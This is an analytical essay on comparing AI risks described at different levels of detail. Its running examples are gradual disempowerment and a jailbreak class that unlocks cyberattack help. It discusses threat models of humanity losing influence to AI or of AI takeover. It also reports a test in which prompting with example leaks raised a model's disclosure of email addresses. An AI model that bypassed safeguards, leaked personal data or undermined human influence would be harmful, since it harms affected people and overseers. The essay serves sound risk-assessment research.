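# Comparing AI risks described at different levels of detail

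## What it means for two risks to be described at different levels

Developers, regulators and researchers usually begin a risk assessment for artificial intelligence (AI) by listing the ways AI systems could cause harm. They then judge how likely and how severe each one is, and use the results to decide where money and attention should go. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a process that runs from planning through identification, analysis and evaluation to mitigation. Assessors rank risks late in this process, but the rankings depend heavily on what they counted as one entry during identification.

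Entries in a list of AI risks vary widely in granularity, which means how many scenarios an entry covers, where it falls in the chain from cause to harm, and what system and period it concerns. A scenario is one specified path from a starting condition to a harm. One entry may cover thousands of scenarios across the whole world and several decades, while another describes a single flaw in a single product. Ranking the two can reflect how the list's author divided up the risks more than how large the risks are.

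Gradual disempowerment and jailbreak classes are near opposite ends of the range of detail, which makes them difficult to compare. Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation in them. A jailbreak class is a family of inputs that get past an AI model's safeguards in a similar way. For example, one class might get a model to help with cyberattacks when it would otherwise refuse.

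Whether gradual disempowerment or the jailbreak is worse has no definite answer until someone specifies which cases each name covers and how likely each case is. Most people would choose gradual disempowerment, and they may well be right. But that name could describe a world in which ministers rely on AI advisers and wages slowly shrink, or one in which humans have died out. The jailbreak might work for two days on one model and help only people who already had a free alternative, or it might go unnoticed for a year while a competent group uses it against electricity networks.

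### Risk as a set of scenarios

A definition from engineering does most of the work of making the question definite. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, held that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does. Each set of answers forms a triplet of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and the damage *x* that it would do. The risk is the whole collection:

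R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

The formula doesn't fix how many lines the list should have or how much each line should contain. Kaplan and Garrick noted that their "scenarios" are really categories of scenarios. "Pipe break" in a reactor, for example, includes breaks of many kinds and sizes, each with slightly different damage. They asked only that the categories be mutually exclusive, so that no event falls under two of them. They also proposed a residual category, with its own probability, for everything the analyst had failed to think of. Broad entries on AI risk lists often serve partly as residual categories without being labeled as such.

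Kaplan and Garrick preferred to describe risk with a curve that gives, for each level of damage, the probability of damage at least that great. They rejected the familiar formula that risk is probability times consequence, which gives the expected damage. Engineers often express this in euros per year, as TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* explains. Expected values are convenient to add up, but different risks can have the same one. For example, a yearly one-in-a-thousand chance of 1,000 deaths and the certainty of one death every year both come to one expected death a year, though hardly anyone would treat them as the same risk.

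To illustrate the difference, suppose an entry contains three mutually exclusive scenarios, with damages of 1, 10 and 100 and probabilities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.01. The chance of damage of at least 1 is 0.41, of at least 10 is 0.11, and of at least 100 is 0.01. The expected damage is 2.3, and over two-fifths of it comes from the least likely scenario. Much of the disagreement about AI concerns the high-damage end of this curve, which the single figure of 2.3 does not show.

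Lists also go wrong when they treat sources of danger, flaws and harms as if all of them were risks. Kaplan and Garrick use "hazard" to mean a source of danger, which exists whether or not it causes harm. The ocean is a hazard, and crossing it in a rowboat is much riskier than crossing it in a liner, because the liner is a safeguard. They express this symbolically as risk = hazard / safeguards. A weakness is a flaw in a safeguard, so it raises the risk without changing the hazard, and it harms nobody until someone exploits it or something triggers it. An event is what then happens at a particular time, such as an intruder shutting down a hospital's network. The outcome is the resulting harm, such as patients going without treatment.

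Kaplan and Garrick counted awareness among the safeguards, since a driver who knows about a hole in the road around the corner faces less risk from it. Awareness of a jailbreak can lower the risk or raise it, because the developer can watch for the jailbreak before repairing it, but attackers who hear of it can start to use it.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

The broad example rests on a specific argument, which Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, presented at a leading machine-learning conference. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile from a nonprofit that gives career advice, restates it as six claims:

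1. Large societal systems, such as economies and governments, roughly serve human interests at present.
2. Several things keep them that way: votes, consumer demand, and the systems' need for human labour and thought.
3. Systems that rely less on people and more on AI will serve human interests less well.
4. AI may win key roles from people partly because it follows its directions more ruthlessly, which worsens the drift.
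5. Drift in one system spreads to others, as when powerful economic actors sway a government.
6. Humans could therefore lose their influence, perhaps permanently, and in the extreme case die out.

In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit summarizes the argument as saying that states and economies treat people well mostly because people are extremely useful to them, and that this reason no longer holds once human thinking stops being useful. This can happen without any AI system deceiving anyone. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a financial firm whose AI traders outperform human ones, and of politicians who win elections with AI advisers. These early adopters gain power, so their rivals copy them. Later, a company's board tries to overrule its AI systems, and the share price falls because the systems had the better strategy.

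In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson raised what is probably the most damaging objection. He argued that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI, meaning AI whose aims differ from those of the people it is supposed to serve, or end with power in the hands of a few humans. Wages may disappear, but people own the capital, so they receive the income from machine labour, and governments can tax whatever AI systems earn. AI may produce most of the culture, but people with money still choose what to consume. The leaders of the United States, China and a handful of companies would have truthful and very capable advisers to warn them, and there are few enough of these leaders to strike a deal. Davidson accepts that most citizens could lose out this way but doubts that everybody could. He guesses that cases where everybody loses out,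 even with the technical problem of alignment solved, are about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the original paper, answered the point about ownership in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. He said that the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but most of the new wealth went to others. Kings who once owned everything became figureheads. People who hold legal title to a vast machine economy, but neither produce anything in it nor decide what it does, may find that nobody honours their title. He admitted that he had no "slam-dunk story" for why humans would not keep collecting a small rent forever.

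His precedents show that people can formally own something without controlling it, which is a substantive reply to Davidson on the economy. They do not address the rest of the objection, because the influence that aristocrats and kings lost went to other people. For all humans to lose influence, AI systems that work for a state or a company would have to serve the organisation itself and bypass the people nominally in charge. We cannot test that premise against history, because every earlier organisation needed human staff.

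In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) raises a different objection to the argument of Kulveit and colleagues and to a related scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller AI harms accumulate until society collapses. Both include only feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out people who interpret what is happening, organise and fight back. Jedlička concludes that such a smooth decline is improbable, and that major social conflict over AI deserves more attention than these scenarios give it. For an assessor, this lowers the probability in one triplet and adds several new triplets, some for violent scenarios.

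The dispute also affects whether gradual disempowerment should be listed as a separate risk. Davidson considers it a useful way to think about misalignment and power concentration, but not an important distinct risk. 80,000 Hours also finds it hard to distinguish from the risk of power-seeking AI. A list with entries for gradual disempowerment, misalignment and power concentration probably breaks the rule that categories should not overlap. When Wiblin asked Duvenaud to divide his probability of "doom" between sudden and gradual routes, Duvenaud gave one figure for both, 70 to 80 per cent by 2100. He thinks the most likely future partly follows the gradual route before ending in an alignment failure or a much faster takeover, so it belongs under both headings.

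### What a jailbreak is

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets an AI model to give help its developer meant it to refuse. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and many add filters that check inputs and outputs. A jailbreak gets past one or more of these safeguards without altering the model, so the model already had the ability that the jailbreak exposes. In the running example, the hazard is the model's skill at breaking into computer systems, the safeguard is its refusal to use that skill for an attacker, and the jailbreak class is a weakness in that refusal. Before a jailbreak leads to harm, someone with a motive has to find it, the model's help has to make a difference to what that person can do, and the target's own defences have to fail. Severity scores for jailbreaks grade the jailbreak itself rather than the harm that might follow.

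### Breadth, position and frame

Breadth is the number of scenarios that an entry covers. Gradual disempowerment is broad even for an AI risk list, and writers give it different endings. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a path from AI capability to widespread use, then to the loss of paid work, and finally to people being unable to afford basic needs. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes people who remain numerous and materially prosperous but permanently lose meaningful influence over civilisation's direction. Duvenaud expects people to live comfortably for a long time, in luxury apartments, before humans and machines begin to compete for land or power. These are different consequences with different probabilities. The jailbreak class also covers more than one scenario, because attackers and targets differ, but an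 analyst with enough time could list most of them.

People can't picture many scenarios at once, so they let one represent the rest. Haugen and Rausand's *Risk Assessment*, a set of lecture slides from a Norwegian university, distinguishes a reference scenario, which represents the likely members of a set, from the worst physically possible case and the worst credible case. An assessor who imagines extinction for gradual disempowerment and a routine data theft for the jailbreak is comparing the worst case of one risk with the reference scenario of the other. The choice of scenarios then determines the ranking before the assessor estimates any probabilities.

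An entry's position is its place in the causal chain. A chain for AI risks can run from a driver, meaning a standing pressure such as competition between firms, through a capability, a weakness and an event to an outcome. Not every path needs every link. The jailbreak class belongs at the weakness link. Gradual disempowerment covers most of the chain: competition drives it, the displacement of workers is an event within it, and lost influence is its outcome, though no safeguard need fail in the technical sense. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* separates the end state from the route. Permanent disempowerment of a surviving humanity requires both the loss of influence and the permanent absence of any realistic means to restore it. Gradual institutional change is one way to reach that end state, and a sudden seizure of control could be another. A list with "gradual disempowerment" and "permanent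 disempowerment" as separate entries therefore places a route beside one of its possible outcomes.

Much of what AI companies do in practice concerns an earlier link in the causal chain. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers of the most advanced models mostly express acceptable risk through capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which a company's framework calls for stronger safeguards. The authors object that using ability as a proxy for risk captures the possibility of harm but often neglects the conditions that help determine whether harm follows, such as who the likely attackers are.

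Assessors also have to agree on what counts as an outcome. Ziosi and colleagues contrast two international standards: ISO 31000, which defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and ISO/IEC Guide 51, which defines it by the probability and severity of harm. If a prosperous population lost its say over the future, that would clearly count under the first definition but perhaps barely under the second. Such judgements can change an estimate substantially. Duvenaud told Wiblin that his estimate of 70 to 80 per cent would fall to 5 or 10 per cent if he thought a future shaped by unrestrained competition was a good one, even though he would still expect the same events.

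An entry's frame is the system and period it covers. The system could be one model, one firm or the world, and the period could be one year or several decades. Someone assessing the jailbreak class would normally look at one developer's model until the developer repairs it. If the same inputs also work on other companies' models, the frame widens, but there is still only one flaw. It is often unclear how far the frame should extend. Ziosi and colleagues find little practical guidance on where to draw the boundary when other firms adapt a model and build it into their own products.

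Probabilities can also cover different periods, a mismatch that is easier to miss. Engineers generally state probabilities per year, as TU Delft notes, while forecasts of AI catastrophe tend to run to a date such as 2100. A steady chance of 1 per cent a year adds up to about 26 per cent over thirty years, so comparing one risk's yearly figure with another's thirty-year figure can reverse their order. Even converting between periods is doubtful for gradual disempowerment because, if the argument for it is right, the danger in any given year depends on how much influence people have already lost, and no constant yearly rate describes it.

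| | Gradual disempowerment | Jailbreak class that unlocks cyberattack help |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Very many scenarios, with endings from comfortable powerlessness to extinction | Fewer scenarios, which differ by attacker, target and time to repair |
| Position | From driver to outcome | Weakness |
| Frame | The world, over decades | One model or several, until repair |

The three counts can vary separately, so they don't form a single scale from "big" to "small", even though the two examples differ on all of them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes situational disempowerment, which arises when a person's use of an AI assistant leaves their actions less in keeping with their own values. Here "disempowerment" applies to one user in one conversation. The paper connects this to the societal level by arguing that teams of humans and AI assistants may outcompete people who work alone, and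 that if the teams' output reflects human values less faithfully, important economic and cultural work will too. Situational disempowerment is thus a proposed cause of the societal process. Counting worrying conversations would measure that cause, but an assessor would still need to know how strong its effect is before drawing any conclusion about the larger risk.

### Size and priority

An assessor who has dealt with all of this and can state how large each risk is must still decide what to work on first. Ranking risks by size means ordering them by the harm they could cause, whereas ranking by priority means ordering pieces of work by how much good the next hour or the next million dollars would do. 80,000 Hours, for example, looks for problems that are large in scale, solvable and neglected. A developer who can close off a class of jailbreaks in an afternoon should usually do so, even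 if the expected harm is small, and doing so implies nothing about how large that risk is relative to gradual disempowerment.

Duvenaud treats the two questions separately when he discusses his own field. He told Wiblin that research on preventing a sudden loss of control is still massively underfunded in absolute terms, and that work on how to keep a whole civilisation serving human interests is even more underfunded in relative terms. He added that progress on the second question is far harder. The second question is also less neglected in one sense, because nobody opposes better institutions.

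Davidson goes further and argues that most work on gradual disempowerment can wait. A takeover by AI, or a coup by people who control it, might become obvious only when it was too late to respond. People would see a gradual process as it unfolded, and by then they would understand it better and have powerful AI to help them. A person could accept Duvenaud's high estimate of the danger and still follow this advice. But the argument that disempowerment could be gradual also gives a reason not to wait, because voters, workers and officials would have to respond using the influence that the process erodes. Duvenaud therefore wants better forecasting, governance and coordination in place before people lose their power in practice. The priority of the work depends at least as much on how long people could still respond effectively as on the size of the final harm, so an assessor has to estimate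 the two separately.

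## Describing every entry on a risk list in the same form

To compare the sizes of two risks, an assessor needs the same kinds of information about both. Published lists rarely provide it, mainly because their compilers work from other people's documents. A flaw in a dataset, taken from one document, can end up next to competition between countries, taken from another, in the same table.

### How the MIT AI Risk Repository mixes levels

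The most comprehensive of these lists is the AI Risk Repository. Its home page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, describes a regularly updated database of more than 1,700 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact number as 1,725. Each entry includes quotations and page numbers from its source, so users can check the original wording.

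The project sorts the entries by domain and by cause. Its Domain Taxonomy has seven domains, such as misinformation and malicious actors, divided into 24 subdomains. Its Causal Taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system caused the risk, whether the result was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. An attacker's jailbreak of a released model, for example, would count as human, intentional and post-deployment.

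The subdomains themselves, which 272 experts have since ranked, fall at different links in the chain from cause to harm:

| Subdomain | What it covers | Link in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics | Developers or states racing to build and deploy AI | Driver |
| Governance failure | Laws and oversight that don't keep up with AI | Driver, or a weakness in society's safeguards |
| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | Abilities such as deception and cyber-offense | Capability |
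| AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks | Exploitable flaws in AI systems, software toolchains and hardware | Weakness, and the event of exploiting it |
| Cyberattacks, weapons development or use and mass harm | People using AI to build or use weapons | Event and outcome |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | People handing over key decisions and losing control of their lives | Event and outcome |

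A single scenario can fall under several of these subdomains. Suppose a company rushes out a model to beat a rival, the model is good at breaking into computers, and an attacker jailbreaks it and uses it to take down a hospital's network. That scenario involves competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities, a security vulnerability and a cyberattack. An assessor who estimated the expected harm from each subdomain and added up the results would count the harm to the hospital four times.

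National statistical offices follow a stricter standard. A United Nations (2013) guideline requires the categories at each level of a classification to be mutually exclusive and to cover the whole population between them. The subdomains can fail this test for harms and still work well as a filing system, because they sort statements about risk rather than the harms themselves. For example, a warning that racing between companies could lead to an accident clearly belongs under competitive dynamics, even though the accident itself belongs under a different subdomain.

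The Causal Taxonomy doesn't solve the problem, because it has no field for a risk's position in the causal chain. A team's lack of diversity and a bias in its dataset could both count as human, unintentional and pre-deployment, though the lack of diversity may be a cause of the bias.

The number of entries is also a poor guide to danger. The April 2025 revision of *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery et al., 2024) sorted 777 risks from 43 taxonomies into 23 subdomains. The number of entries has since more than doubled because more people had published lists of risks, while the number of subdomains has grown by one. A subdomain has many entries when people have written about it often or in detail.

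Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, criticise the repository from an audit firm's point of view. They object that it lists a mechanism ("dataset bias"), a harm ("discriminatory outcomes") and a root cause ("lack of diversity in development teams") side by side. An auditor would measure the harm, probe the mechanism and recommend a change to the cause, but a flat list doesn't distinguish between them. They also point out that equivalent ideas from different sources appear as separate entries, and that there are too many entries for planning an audit.

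They call this "the cost of comprehensiveness" rather than a mistake by the compilers. There is a good case for keeping the sources' wording. If an editor rewrote "lack of diversity in development teams" as "discrimination that results from uniform development teams", the entry would fit a common form better, but it would contain a causal claim that the original author may not have made. Later users could not tell the editor's judgement from the source's. It makes sense to keep the repository's entries as they are and rewrite them in a separate document that links to each original.

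### Taxonomies with fixed levels

Some taxonomies assign every entry to a numbered or named level. This shows which entries are broader than others, but what a level means depends on the rule for assigning entries to it.

Zeng, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)*, built a four-level taxonomy of risks from the bottom up. They read eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China, and 16 policies from nine AI developers, line by line. They reworded similar prohibitions to share one name, which produced 314 detailed risks. They then grouped these into 45 categories, then 16, and finally four: system and operational risks, content safety risks, societal risks, and legal and rights-related risks.

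Zeng and colleagues' treatment of professional advice shows how the wording of policies affects the bottom level. OpenAI prohibited tailored legal, medical and financial advice without review by a qualified person. Google's policy for its Gemma models prohibited the unlicensed practice of any profession, and named accounting as well as law, medicine and finance. Zeng and colleagues recorded advice in law, medicine and finance as shared risks and added accounting as a separate one because Google's policy named it, although naming it did not make bad accounting advice from a chatbot more likely.

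The catalogue also leaves out the policies of Microsoft, Amazon and some other companies because they were judged too general to add new categories. That makes sense for a catalogue of prohibitions, but it means that a risk appears in detail where a company or government wrote about it in detail, so the number of bottom-level entries doesn't measure importance. System and operational risks, which include attacks on computer security, account for only 38 of the 314 entries.

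Gradual disempowerment is unlikely to appear among the risks this method identifies. The chosen policies restrict what people may do with AI, but the argument for gradual disempowerment is that it could happen even if companies, voters and officials all follow the rules.

Software security has a longer history with the same problem. The Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue run by the American nonprofit MITRE, uses four main levels for types of software flaw:

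- A pillar is a broad theme, such as failure to make unsafe input harmless.
- A class is narrower but usually independent of any programming language or product. Injection, where a program treats an outsider's text as instructions, is a class.
- A base weakness has enough detail to suggest ways to detect and prevent it. In SQL injection, for example, the text becomes a command to a database.
- A variant concerns a particular language or technology, such as SQL injection through Hibernate, a tool that connects Java programs to databases.

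MITRE also advises anyone recording a real vulnerability to choose a base or variant entry if one fits. It discourages using pillars and many classes for this purpose because such broad labels give little information about what went wrong or how to fix it. Broad entries remain useful for finding related flaws and summarising many reports.

An AI risk list could separate recording from summarising in the same way. A developer who finds a way past a model's safeguards would record it as narrowly as the evidence allows, and a board choosing between research programmes would see a broader entry that includes it. But the catalogue is easier to keep consistent than an AI risk list, because all four of its levels describe weaknesses. Gradual disempowerment would not fit in it, nor would the cyberattack that might follow a jailbreak.

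Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, start from the opposite end, with the properties of an AI system. Probabilistic risk assessment is a method from industries such as nuclear power, where engineers estimate how likely each sequence of failures is and how much damage it would do. To find the sequences for an AI system, the team uses a hierarchy of five levels, which PRA for AI's *A Taxonomy for More Comprehensive AI Hazard Identification* sets out on the project's website:

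| Level | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| TL0 | Four aspect categories: capabilities, domain knowledge, affordances (the ways a system can interact with its surroundings) and impact domains | Impact domains |
| TL1 | Groups within each category | Societal |
| TL2 | Individual aspects | Collective autonomy and governance |
| TL3 | Clusters of related hazards | Not yet on the website |
| TL4 | Individual hazards | Not yet on the website |

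This hierarchy is better than the others at showing where an entry falls on the path to harm. Capabilities, knowledge and affordances are "source aspects", where a path can begin, and impact domains contain "terminal aspects", where it ends. Assessors work forward from the sources and backward from the harms. In the jailbreak example, the sources would include access control and knowledge of software engineering, and the path could end at societal infrastructure. The path for gradual disempowerment would end at collective autonomy and governance.

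The method's main difficulty with gradual disempowerment is that assessors tailor the analysis to one AI system, but many systems could together displace people from the economy without any one of them doing much. An assessment could find that each of a thousand systems contributes only a little and miss the danger they pose together. The website has not yet illustrated the levels where specific hazards belong, so it is hard to judge how evenly the team would divide those hazards.

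Galdon Clavell and colleagues give the clearest rule for when to stop dividing risks into smaller ones. Their taxonomy has 10 categories, 21 sub-groups and 70 subcategories. They split a subcategory if assessing it would take two different methods, and merge two if auditors would always test them together. They also separate each risk from the mechanisms through which it appears. For instance, worse outcomes for protected groups are one risk, and its mechanisms include barriers for disabled people and poorer service for some groups.

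Under this rule, a jailbreak class would most naturally be a mechanism, and the help it releases would be part of a broader risk of misuse. Gradual disempowerment is harder to fit because no single test of a product could measure it. The nearest category, autonomy and agency, covers overreliance and the loss of meaningful human control, but Eticas has not yet published it because its tests need more work. Eticas acknowledges that its structure came from the systems it audited and is not a neutral division of risks. A rule based on testability also suits Eticas commercially, since it sells tests. It gives away its established categories but keeps most of its tests and severity thresholds private. Using the same list to decide which dangers deserve money would favour those that are easy to test.

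### Choosing categories for a ranking

People who rank environmental and security risks met these difficulties long before AI became a concern. In *Categorizing Risks for Risk Ranking*, Morgan, Florig and colleagues (2000) noted that nobody can rank thousands of separate hazards, so any practical ranking must group them. They argued that grouping hazards requires value choices, which can have important effects on the ranking.

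A list of AI risks that groups harms by technology might divide scams against elderly people among voice cloning, chatbots and fake images. A list that groups harms by victim would put these scams under one heading, where the total loss would be easier to see. Both lists could be accurate and complete, so the facts about fraud do not settle which one to use. The choice depends on whether officials should think first about technologies or about the people harmed.

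Morgan and colleagues advised most organisations to begin by categorising risks by either environmental loadings or initiating events, then adjust the categories for other considerations. A loading is an amount of something harmful that enters the environment, such as tonnes of a pollutant. An initiating event is what sets off an accident. The distinction carries over well to AI. The jailbreak example has a natural initiating event, the moment when an attacker first gets forbidden help. Gradual disempowerment has no initiating event, so a list limited to such events would leave it out. But it does have something like a loading, which is the share of work and decisions that passes from people to AI systems each year.

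They also recommended drawing on several ways of categorising the risks. Ideally, people would repeat the ranking several times with different categories. They doubted that government agencies would have the money or patience for this, but thought that other groups might do it and contribute the results to public decisions. Repeating a ranking takes less work now that software can regroup a list in seconds, although experts still have to judge each new set of categories.

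In *Assessing Homeland Security Risks*, Lundberg and Willis (2015) chose ten hazards to compare for the US Department of Homeland Security. They wanted the set to be logically consistent, administratively comparable, equitable, and comparable given people's cognitive limits and biases. The department's programmes divide risks by target, city, sector or hazard. Lundberg and Willis concluded that no division is correct for every purpose, and that it should suit the decision and the organisation making it.

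These criteria can conflict on an AI list. Logical consistency favours describing every entry at the same link in the chain, such as events. Administrative convenience favours one entry per team, and a company may have separate teams for jailbreaks, hiring bias and economic research. An equitable list would also need to include harms to people who are not represented when it is drawn up. Meeting all four criteria perfectly is probably impossible, so whoever draws up a list should state which one they prioritised.

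A later study for the same department, *Homeland Security National Risk Characterization* (Willis, Tighe and colleagues, 2018), screened risks before comparing them. It included only discrete events, such as floods, hurricanes and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and persistent phenomena, such as drug trafficking. It excluded both the effects of hazards, such as the loss of a fishery, and things that only alter other hazards, such as climate change.

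The same rule would change the comparison between the two running examples. Gradual disempowerment could enter the list as a persistent phenomenon. The list would exclude competition between AI companies because it is a driver, and the jailbreak class because it only makes another hazard worse. Gradual disempowerment would then be compared with cyberattacks that use AI, and that entry would include the jailbreak as one of the things that make such attacks more likely.

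Under this rule, a driver that affects many hazards has no entry of its own. Climate change can worsen floods, droughts, hurricanes and wildfires, but someone who reads only the final list could underestimate the value of slowing it. Competition between AI companies plausibly has an equally wide influence. An assessor who screens out drivers therefore needs a separate record of which entries each driver affects.

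Other researchers have concluded that the search for one correct list is a mistake. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to classify AI harms coherently by compiling existing taxonomies exhaustively and by picking risks from databases. They eventually abandoned the universal taxonomy because they decided that the differences between taxonomies were useful information about who was assessing the risk and what that person valued.

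Raman and colleagues draw on a sociological theory that distinguishes the source of a risk from the valued thing at stake, and treats both as dependent on the person making the judgement. They illustrate this with AI models that state false things as fact. A developer may see a threat to sales and reputation. A company that adapts the model may worry more about undisclosed training data, which makes the model hard to correct. For an individual user, the danger may be relying too much on the answers, and for a news organisation, it may be that the public no longer trusts any source.

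They still see large benefits in a standard taxonomy for comparing and reporting risks, if it reflects national, cultural and organisational attitudes as well as the research literature. They chose eight categories for their own work: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; model autonomy; persuasion and manipulation; deception; toxicity; discrimination; and socioeconomic disruption. These categories mix capabilities, events and outcomes. They note that the categories overlap, since an attacker could use a highly autonomous model in a cyberattack.

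Their argument is persuasive against a single set of categories, but it doesn't rule out a single form. The four views of false statements differ mostly in the outcome and the people affected. One record could describe the false statements once and list a separate outcome for each group. People could still disagree about which outcome matters most, but they would know they were discussing the same flaw.

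### A common record

Experience also suggests that a form lasts longer than a set of categories. Golpayegani and colleagues developed a machine-readable vocabulary for AI risks while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, and revised it through seven versions of the law. The main concepts, such as risk source, vulnerability and consequence, stayed largely the same. The more specific terms kept changing, so the researchers moved them to a separate vocabulary that they could update independently.

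The vocabulary separates a consequence, the direct result of a risk, from an impact, which is what that result does to people, society or the environment. If a hospital's network fails, the failure is the consequence and a patient's missed treatment is the impact. The vocabulary also has a field for the people subject to an AI system. Its designers meant it mainly for documenting particular systems, but they deliberately left open what kind of thing can have a risk.

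One page per entry is enough to compare risks by hand. The page lists the entry's driver, weakness, event, outcome and frame, with separate outcomes for a typical case and the worst credible case. It also lists the affected group, the broader parent entry and the narrower child entries. Causal links to other entries go on a separate line.

The two outcomes prevent an assessor from comparing a typical case of one risk with the worst case of another. Lundberg and Willis similarly recorded both the average number of deaths a year and the greatest number in a single event. Their summary sheets described each hazard with the same 17 attributes, chosen from 41 in the literature. They included economic, social and environmental damage because a comparison based only on deaths would understate the risk of cyberattacks, and one without environmental damage would understate the risk of oil spills.

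For the running examples, the record could look like this:

| Field | Gradual disempowerment | Jailbreak class that unlocks cyberattack help |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | Organisations that rely on AI outcompete those that rely on people | Attackers want cheaper and faster ways to break into networks |
| Weakness | Institutions treat people well largely because they need them, and other protections may not hold once that need ends | A family of inputs gets past the model's refusals and filters |
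| Event | AI systems take over most work and most decisions in companies and governments | An attacker uses the model's help to enter an organisation's network |
| Outcome, typical case | People live comfortably but can't change how the economy or the state works | A company loses customer data and several days of work |
| Outcome, worst credible case | People lose influence permanently and later die out (disputed) | Hospitals or electricity networks fail for weeks, and people die |
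| Affected group | Everyone, or everyone except a small elite (disputed) | The organisation and the people who depend on it |
| Frame | The world, from now to 2100 | One developer's model, from discovery to repair |
| Parent entry | Loss of human influence, whether sudden or gradual | Jailbreaks of AI models |
| Child entries | Loss of influence over the economy, over culture and over the state | Individual jailbreaks in the class |
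| Causal links | Individual users' dependence on AI may contribute; misalignment and concentration of power overlap with it | Contributes to cyberattacks that use AI |

Disputed cells matter more than undisputed ones. Tom Davidson objects that a few people would keep their power. This objection appears in the row for the affected group, and accepting it would move much of the harm to an entry for concentrated power. If an assessor wrote only "everyone" in that cell, the record would leave out the main disagreement about the risk. When the possible answers lead to very different outcomes, it is better to write two records and give each its own probability.

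The entry in the weakness cell for gradual disempowerment is a weakness only in a loose sense, because no engineer designed people's usefulness as a safeguard. Their usefulness still acts as a safeguard in Kaplan and Garrick's sense, because it reduces the harm that powerful institutions do. Writing this weakness down also makes it easier to see that one possible response is to create laws or rights that would protect people even if nobody needed their labour.

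Parents and causes need separate lines because they affect totals differently. The total for a class of jailbreaks already includes the harm from each jailbreak in it, so adding that harm again would count it twice. By contrast, the class is only one possible cause of cyberattacks that use AI, and many such attacks would happen without it. Galdon Clavell and colleagues make similar distinctions when they match their categories to other frameworks, marking each match as exact, close, broad, narrow or merely related. One of their published entries, on worse outcomes for protected groups, has ten matches across eight frameworks, none of them exact. One of the ten is a requirement to carry out an impact assessment, which is an activity rather than a harm.

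The frame should also include the conditions behind any measurement. Galdon Clavell and colleagues applied their grades to published test results for an early version of GPT-4, in which researchers put email addresses into the model's input and checked whether it would reveal them. The model revealed none of them with no examples to imitate. The rate rose to 51 per cent after one example of a model revealing an address, and to 84 per cent after three. An entry that reads "the model leaks personal data" or "the jailbreak works" could refer to any of these results.

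Once both records are complete, the assessor can choose which line to compare. For a decision about research funding, the assessor would usually compare the events and their outcomes, treating the jailbreak class as one contributor to cyberattacks that use AI. A developer deciding what to repair this week would compare weaknesses, which would not include gradual disempowerment.

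## How splitting and merging categories changes a ranking

Two assessors can fill in every record the same way, agree on every figure, and still produce different rankings because one divides a danger into more entries than the other. Suppose cyberattacks that use AI have an expected loss of 60 and scams that use AI have an expected loss of 30. The first assessor gives each danger one entry, so cyberattacks rank first. The second splits cyberattacks by target into hospitals, electricity, water, banks, telephone networks and government offices, each with an expected loss of 10. Scams then rank first, and cyberattacks take places two to seven. A foundation that pays only for work on the top entry would fund a different field depending on which list it received.

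Merging categories raises the rank of the combined entry, so anyone who wants a danger to rank higher can define it more broadly. A single entry for all harm from AI would rank first on any list, but it would be too broad to act on.

Whether to merge or split the categories depends on what the reader can change. If better safeguards in AI models would reduce all six kinds of attack, the combined figure of 60 is the one to compare with the cost of those safeguards. If every target needs its own defences, a programme to protect hospitals competes for money on its own figure of 10, against a risk with a figure of 30.

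The effect of splitting also depends on how the list is ordered. No part of a danger can have a larger expected loss than the whole, so splitting can only move a danger down a list ordered by expected loss. But it can move a danger up a list ordered by severity alone. For example, "cyberattacks that black out a whole country" have a much higher average loss than "cyberattacks", because the narrower category leaves out thousands of minor thefts.

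### Adding the parts back together

Assessors can undo a split by adding the expected losses of the parts, as long as no loss appears in two entries. Nested risks, where one entry contains or causes another, break this condition. An example is cyberattacks that use AI and the jailbreak class that makes some of them possible. If these cyberattacks have an expected loss of 60, and 15 of that comes from attacks that rely on the jailbreak, the two entries add up to 75, though the expected loss is still only 60. The extra 15 makes every other risk look like a smaller share of the total. An assessor can fix this by leaving the jailbreak out of the sum or by reducing the cyberattack entry to the 45 that comes from other attacks.

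In *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, Murphy and Matthews (2026) propose scoring AI risks with 64 observable factors. They accept that a few factors will partly measure the same thing, arguing that small overlaps hardly affect a score that adds many factors together. That is reasonable when each factor counts for little, but nested risks can overlap completely.

Probabilities are harder to add than expected losses, because two events can both happen. For events with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance that at least one happens lies between two bounds:

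max(p₁, …, pₙ) ≤ P(at least one) ≤ min(1, p₁ + … + pₙ)

The chance equals the lower bound if the less likely events happen only when the most likely one does. It equals the sum if no two of the events can happen together. If the events are independent, the chance falls between the bounds, at 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

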